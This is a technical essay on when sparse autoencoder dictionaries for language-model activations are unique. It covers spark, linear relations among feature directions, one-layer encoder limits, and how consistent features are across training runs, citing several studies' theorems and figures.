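In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Elhage and colleagues trained small artificial networks to compress many sparse features into a few dimensions and then reconstruct them. In some of these networks, two features had opposite directions, and in others, five features formed a regular pentagon in a plane. An opposite pair has spark 2, because v and −v add up to zero. A pentagon has spark 3, because no two of its directions are parallel but any three vectors in a plane are linearly dependent. If v₁, v₂ and v₃ are consecutive unit vectors of the pentagon, then v₁ + v₃ = 0.618v₂, so features 1 and 3 active at equal strength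 produce the same vector as feature 2 at 0.618 times that strength.

Engels and colleagues reported in 2025 that some language models place the days of the week around a circle. If the circle's centre is the origin, the seven directions lie in a plane and have spark 3. If the circle lies in a plane that misses the origin, any three of the directions are independent and any four are dependent, so the spark is 4. Word vectors also approximately satisfy king − man = queen − woman. If four columns of a dictionary satisfied this exactly, its spark would be at most 4. If one column is the sum of two others, the spark is at most 3. Peng and colleagues give the example of "sidewalktree", an invented word for a tree beside a sidewalk.

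| Arrangement | Relation | Spark | Largest guaranteed k |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite pair | v + (−v) = 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Pentagon in a plane | v₁ + v₃ = 0.618v₂ | 3 | 1 |
| Days on a circle around the origin | Any three are dependent | 3 | 1 |
| Sum of two directions | u + v = w | At most 3 | 1 |
| Exact analogy | king + woman = queen + man | At most 4 | 1 |

A full-spark dictionary with 4,096 rows guarantees uniqueness up to k = 2,048. Any one of these relations lowers the limit to a single active feature, and an opposite pair removes the guarantee. A guarantee that covers every support and every choice of coefficients is therefore practically useless for a dictionary that contains such relations.

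### When a relation causes ambiguity

An analogy between words does not have to be a relation between columns. Suppose that the dictionary has independent columns for male, female and royal, and that the vectors for the words are

man = male, woman = female, king = male + royal, queen = female + royal.

Then king − man = queen − woman holds exactly, although the columns are independent. A relation appears only if the dictionary also has a column for king or queen. Peng and colleagues found that narrow sparse autoencoders do learn columns that mix other features in this way. In one with 2,048 columns, the column for words that begin with "ab" was roughly 0.85 times the "ab" direction plus 0.36 times the "a" direction, both taken from an autoencoder with 131,072 columns. Related columns also became less similar as the width grew. The median cosine between columns for prefixes that begin with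 "a" fell from 0.144 at about 32,000 columns to 0.008 at 131,072. Some relations may therefore arise because the dictionary is too narrow, but small cosines do not rule out a relation among three or four columns, as the Steiner frames show.

Most autoencoders allow only nonnegative coefficients. This makes opposite pairs less harmful, because a negative coefficient on −v can no longer replace a positive coefficient on v. Some ambiguity remains if both features can be active at once, since strengths 3 and 1 give the same activation as strengths 2 and 0. Nonnegativity does not help with the pentagon or the analogy, where both sides of the relation have positive coefficients.

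A relation endangers a support only if the support contains at least half of the circuit. For the analogy, this means two of the four columns. Even then, most choices of strengths for two active columns are safe. King and woman have a rival with two columns only if their strengths are equal. Three active columns are always ambiguous, even with nonnegative coefficients. For strengths p, q and r, where p is at most q,

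p king + q woman + r queen = (q − p) woman + (p + r) queen + p man.

If features were active independently, such coincidences would be rare. With 100 of 65,536 features active at random, the chance that at least two of four given columns are active is about 1.4 in 100,000, and the chance of at least three is about 1.4 in 100 million. But the features in an analogy are related in meaning, so they are likely to appear in the same texts.

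Nelson and colleagues use this dependence on actual supports to weaken the premise. They require near-isometry, meaning that Ax has nearly the same length as x, only on unions of two supports that occur in the data. They prove that if two autoencoders satisfy this condition and reconstruct the same sufficiently varied data with little error, their dictionaries and coefficients are nearly the same up to the order and signs of the columns. Any remaining differences vanish as the error goes to zero.

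This condition is much easier to check than the spark, but the measure used to check it can miss an exact linear dependence among columns. The measure is the average squared difference between 1 and the eigenvalues of the matrix of inner products among 2k columns. All the eigenvalues are 1 if the columns are perpendicular unit vectors, and at least one is 0 if the columns are linearly dependent. With 80 columns, a single zero eigenvalue adds only 1/80, or 0.0125, to the average. A standard autoencoder on the small language model Pythia-160M scored 0.183, and training to reduce this measure lowered the score to 0.114. Either score is high enough to allow several exact dependences.

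Relations in real models are also only approximate, which can restore full spark but still leaves the features hard to distinguish. Suppose king + woman and queen + man differ by a vector of length η. An activation halfway between them is η/2 from each, so an error of that size can make the two readings equally good. An approximate relation is harmless only if η is large compared with the error in the activation or its reconstruction.

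### Average sparsity and reconstruction error

The theorem requires a limit on the number of active features in each activation, but many autoencoders control only the average number. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) describe the main types in *Position*. A TopK autoencoder keeps the k largest readings for every input. BatchTopK keeps an average of k per input across a batch. JumpReLU learns a threshold for each column and uses a penalty to move the average count towards a target.

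An average can hide activations that the theorem does not cover. The dictionary with columns a0 to a4 has spark 5, so the guarantee holds up to k = 2. If half of the activations have one active feature and half have three, the average is 2. One of the activations with three active features could be

a0 + 6a2 + a4 = 4a1 + 4a3,

and a search for the sparsest solution would then return two features that were not active.

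Minimising the average number of nonzero coefficients over a whole data set can still recover the original dictionary. Garfinkle and Hillar (2016) prove this in *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation* for sufficiently varied data, but each of the original coefficient vectors must still be k-sparse.

Reconstruction error is a larger departure from the theorem. Nelson and colleagues scaled activations from Pythia-160M to length 1 and trained four types of autoencoder on them, each with 4,096 columns, 40 of them active. The mean squared error was between 0.148 and 0.179, so the unreconstructed part of an activation typically had a length of about 0.4.

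With an error ε of 0.4 and a lower isometry constant γ of 1/2, the stability bound 2ε/γ allows an error of length up to 1.6 in the coefficient vector, for an activation of length 1. Errors this large also affect approximate analogies. If king and woman are perpendicular unit vectors, their sum has length 1.41, and a 40 per cent error has length 0.57. The two sides of the analogy would then have to differ by more than 1.1 to remain distinguishable. For comparison, the two sides would differ by 2 if all four words were perpendicular unit vectors, with no relation between them.

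In an experiment on synthetic data, two training runs agreed almost completely when the error was close to zero. Nelson and colleagues generated exact sums of 40 directions from a random dictionary with 768 rows and 4,096 columns. Such a dictionary has spark 769 with probability one, far above 2k = 80. They measured the overlap between two runs as the number of active columns the runs shared divided by the number active in either run. A standard TopK autoencoder had a squared error of 0.447 and an overlap of 0.113. A version that allowed negative coefficients, encouraged near-isometry and refined its choice over five steps had an error of 0.001 and an overlap of 0.997.

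Together, the same changes did not increase the overlap on Pythia-160M. The refined encoder had the lowest error, 0.148, but its overlap was 0.375, slightly below the standard version's 0.398. Allowing negative coefficients without the other changes gave the best overlap, 0.631, with a slightly higher error than the standard version. Nelson and colleagues suspect that training fails to find the best solution. Another possibility is that real activations are not exact sums of 40 directions.

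### Learning the dictionary

Sparse representations can be unique even when the dictionary is unknown, if the data are varied enough. Hillar and Sommer (2011) prove in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?* that if the spark of A exceeds 2k, enough k-sparse combinations of its columns determine both A and the coefficients. As in Kruskal's theorem, the order and scale of the columns are not determined.

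The proof is short for k = 1. Let the data be the n columns of A, and suppose another dictionary B with n columns represents each of them as a multiple of a single column of B. Two columns of A cannot be multiples of the same column of B, because they would then be parallel and the spark of A would be 2. The n columns of A therefore correspond to n different columns of B, so the dictionaries agree up to order and scale. Limiting B to n columns is essential, because a dictionary with one column for every activation would always fit.

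For larger k, Hillar and Sommer show that k + 1 random samples from each possible support are enough with probability one. Collecting that many samples is practical only for small dictionaries. With n = 16 and k = 3, there are 560 supports, so 2,240 samples are enough, but with n = 65,536 and k = 50, there are more than 10¹⁷⁶ supports.

Garfinkle and Hillar relax this requirement. Data from only n well-chosen supports can be enough, although their general bound requires an enormous number of samples from each. They also show that the error in the recovered columns is at most proportional to the size of the noise. The original dictionary does not need spark above 2k either. Their example has the columns e1, e2, e3, e4, e5 and e1 + e3 + e5, so its spark is 4, too low for k = 2. But if the data contain only neighbouring pairs of columns, with the sixth next to the first, no two pairs together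 make up the dependent set {1, 3, 5, 6}, so the data determine the dictionary. An exact analogy among four features would likewise be harmless if no two supports in the data together contained all four.

Features that always occur together are a different problem. Suppose that a dog feature is active only when an animal feature is active too, with strengths q and p. Peng and colleagues point out that, for any λ ≥ 0,

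p animal + q dog = (p + λq) animal + q(dog − λ animal).

Both sides use two columns with nonnegative coefficients, and in both the features are active on exactly the same inputs. The data therefore do not determine the dog direction, even if the dictionary has full spark. This ambiguity does not matter if the feature is used only to detect dogs, but it does if the direction is added to an activation to change the network's behaviour, because each λ changes the activation differently.

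### Agreement between training runs

Song and colleagues apply Hillar and Sommer's theorem to sparse autoencoders. Their spark condition is uniform uniqueness, which is equivalent to a spark above 2k. They compare two dictionaries by matching the columns one to one to maximize the average absolute cosine between matched columns. An average of 1 means the dictionaries are the same up to order and scale.

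The first test used a random dictionary with d = 8, n = 16 and k = 3. Its spark is 9 with probability one, well above 2k = 6, and the 50,000 samples were far more than the 2,240 that suffice when every support is equally represented. The TopK autoencoder had the correct n and k and matched the true dictionary with a score of 0.97. An autoencoder that penalised the sum of absolute coefficients scored 0.63. With only eight dimensions, two unrelated random dictionaries of this size would score roughly 0.6, so the second autoencoder had recovered very little.

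Scores fell when the number of columns differed from the number of true features. With 80 true features and 160 columns, the TopK autoencoders scored 0.95 against the true features but only 0.77 against each other, because several columns could represent the same feature. With 800 true features and 80 columns, the scores were 0.75 and 0.60. Agreement between runs can therefore understate how well each run has recovered the true features.

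On Pythia-160M, TopK autoencoders with 16,384 columns had an agreement score of about 0.80. Matched random columns would score only about 0.15 in the 768 dimensions of Pythia's activations, so chance cannot explain this agreement. Song and colleagues chose the settings that gave the highest agreement across three runs, so the 0.80 reflects careful tuning. The score also depended heavily on how often a feature was active, averaging 0.51 for the rarest group and 0.96 for the most frequent.

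Two autoencoders can learn similar columns and still use different ones to represent the same activation. In Nelson and colleagues' experiments, standard autoencoders on Pythia-160M had a similar column score of 0.81, but their overlap of 0.398 means that two runs shared only about 23 of the 40 active columns for a typical activation. This can happen even when the dictionaries are identical. In the dictionary that Nelson and colleagues use to prove that uniqueness can fail, four columns lie in one plane, so either of two pairs can produce the same part of an activation. Two autoencoders with this dictionary can therefore use different pairs, and knowing the dictionary exactly would not show which pair is right.

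### The round-trip property

Song and colleagues also argue that training pushes a TopK autoencoder towards a spark above 2k. An autoencoder with encoder E has the round-trip property if E(Ax) = x for every k-sparse x. This property requires a spark above 2k, because otherwise two different k-sparse vectors would have the same image under A, and E would have to return both for the same input.

This proof is correct for any encoder, but the usual one-layer encoder cannot return every k-sparse vector exactly when n exceeds d and k is at least 2. Such an encoder computes wᵢ·y + bᵢ for each feature i and either returns that value or replaces it with zero.

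1. Activate two features i and j with positive strengths p and q, so that y = paᵢ + qaⱼ.
2. The encoder must return p for feature i, so p(wᵢ·aᵢ) + q(wᵢ·aⱼ) + bᵢ = p.
3. This equation holds for all positive p and q only if wᵢ·aᵢ = 1, wᵢ·aⱼ = 0 and bᵢ = 0.
4. The same is true of every pair of features. If W is the matrix with rows wᵢ, then WA is the n × n identity matrix, which has rank n.
5. But W has only d columns, so the rank of WA is at most d, which is less than n.

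For k = 1 there is no contradiction. If the columns have length 1 and no two are parallel, the active column is the one whose inner product with the observed vector has the largest absolute value, and that inner product is its coefficient.

An encoder can miss an active feature even when the dictionary is well conditioned. The five simplex vectors in four dimensions have spark 5, so every 2-sparse representation is unique, and the cosine between any two of them is −1/4. Suppose two features are active with strengths 4 and 1, and the encoder reads each feature by taking the inner product of the activation with that feature's column. The readings are 4 − 1/4 = 3.75 and 1 − 4/4 = 0, so the encoder misses the weaker feature even though the activation determines it.

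*Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) had already proved that one-layer encoders cannot recover every k-sparse vector when n exceeds d. It also explains why this is compatible with earlier, more favourable results, which guarantee recovery with high probability for vectors drawn from some distribution, or only near the true dictionary. The round-trip property requires recovery of every k-sparse vector.

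Song and colleagues derive the round-trip property from two conditions on the training data. The autoencoder must reconstruct every activation exactly, and every k-sparse vector must be the encoder's output for some activation. They acknowledge that nobody can verify the second condition on a finite data set. In fact, no finite data set can satisfy it, because there are infinitely many k-sparse vectors. Even with unlimited data, a one-layer encoder could not meet both conditions, because together they imply the round-trip property, which such an encoder cannot have.

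We can infer little about the spark from exact reconstruction alone. Elad's matrix, with columns e1, e2, e3, e4 and f = e1 + e2, has spark 3. If the data combine at most two of the first four columns, an encoder that reads off the four coordinates and never uses f still reconstructs all the data exactly with at most two active columns. In *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency*, Wang, Quach and colleagues (2025) nevertheless restate the result as if exact sparsity and zero error were enough.

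One experiment shows that a high spark in the true dictionary does not ensure that training recovers the dictionary. The experiment used a random dictionary with 80 rows and 100 columns, and some features were much more frequent than others. With five active features, the theorem requires a spark above 10, and the dictionary's spark was 81. Ordinary TopK autoencoders matched the true columns with an average cosine similarity of only 0.48. Autoencoders trained to put the columns in a fixed order reached 0.81, with less than a third of the reconstruction error.

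A better encoder helps only if the learned columns are good. On synthetic data, Nelson and colleagues took an autoencoder that allowed negative coefficients, kept its learned dictionary, and replaced its encoder with matching pursuit. The overlap between runs rose from 0.487 to 0.914. On Pythia-160M, the same replacement lowered the overlap from 0.631 to 0.398. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) also found that an iterative solver could not make up for a poor dictionary, since with the autoencoder's columns held fixed, the solver still did worse than a sparse coding method that learned its own dictionary. The proof about one-layer encoders therefore identifies one cause of failure, and replacing the encoder does not remove the others.

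### Dictionaries of different sizes

Nobody knows how many features a network has, so a result about dictionaries with the correct number of columns is of limited use. Peng and colleagues compare dictionaries of different sizes. They assume that every activation is an exact nonnegative combination of at most k columns from a dictionary with n columns, and that every set of 2k columns is linearly independent by a fixed margin. They also assume that every set of k features occurs in the data with enough different strengths.

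Under these assumptions, any smaller dictionary that describes the activations exactly, and whose columns meet the corresponding independence condition, needs at least 2k active features for some activation. If the original has a million columns and k is 100, for example, such a dictionary with just one column fewer needs at least 200 active features for some activation. Every exact dictionary, whatever its size, needs at least k active features for some activation, and the original is the only one with n columns that never needs more than k.

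The proof connects each original column to the new columns needed to build it. If the new dictionary never needs 2k active columns, every group of original columns is connected to at least as many new ones. By Hall's marriage theorem, each original column can then be matched with a different new column, so the new dictionary cannot have fewer columns than the original.

The richness assumption is as demanding as Hillar and Sommer's, because all sets of k features must occur. Real autoencoders also only approximate the activations, so Peng and colleagues prove a second result for dictionaries that are inexact and too small. If no feature always accompanies another and the features' strengths vary enough, a dictionary with nearly the smallest possible error recovers the most frequent features. The number of features guaranteed can be small. If a feature's frequency is inversely proportional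 to the square of its frequency rank, the guaranteed number grows only in proportion to √m for a dictionary with m columns, which for 4,096 columns is 64 times an unknown constant.

Peng and colleagues measured much higher stability in their autoencoders for two text-embedding models, which turn a text into a single vector. They counted a column as persistent if every larger autoencoder had a column whose cosine with it was at least 0.7. At a width of 4,096, 72.6 per cent of the columns were persistent for one model and 69.4 per cent for the other. When they instead compared features by the inputs that activated them, the shares were 59.7 and 66.4 per cent.

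Autoencoders trained on different collections of text shared between 26 and 59 per cent of their columns. With principal component analysis, which finds the perpendicular directions of greatest variation, the overlap was at most 15 per cent and usually zero. The shared columns are therefore unlikely to reflect only a general similarity between the collections.

These results support the idea that the embeddings have a preferred set of directions, at least for frequent features. The matching criterion is fairly loose, since a cosine of 0.7 allows an angle of about 45 degrees. Embeddings may also differ from the activations inside a language model, and Peng and colleagues suggest testing those activations next.

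### Unstable features

Results from a large language model are less favourable. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders with about 131,000 columns on a layer of Llama 3 8B, changing only the random starting point. The runs shared 30 per cent of their features. They conclude that the features are a useful way to break down activations but not a complete list of what the model uses.

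They also found TopK autoencoders less stable than those that penalise absolute values, even at the same sparsity, whereas Song and colleagues found TopK among the most stable. The two studies used different models, widths and settings, so neither ranking is likely to hold in general. Their figures are not directly comparable, because the 30 per cent is a share of matched features and the 0.80 is an average cosine. Rare features may explain part of the gap, since they agree less well between runs and wide dictionaries have room for more of them.

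*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) reports that, across models, layers and types of autoencoder, stable features carried most of the information needed to reconstruct activations and preserve the model's predictions. Unstable features were mostly rare and had little effect individually. Their columns differed between runs but were concentrated in the same low-dimensional subspaces, so these features were not simply noise.

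One would expect this from the spark if many feature directions lie in a small subspace. More than r directions in an r-dimensional subspace have a spark of at most r + 1, so the theorem guarantees uniqueness only for combinations of at most r/2 of them, or one in a plane. In the synthetic model in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, autoencoders can likewise recover the subspace while different runs divide it into different columns. One could then reliably measure how much of an activation lies in the subspace, even though the individual features found there would change between runs.
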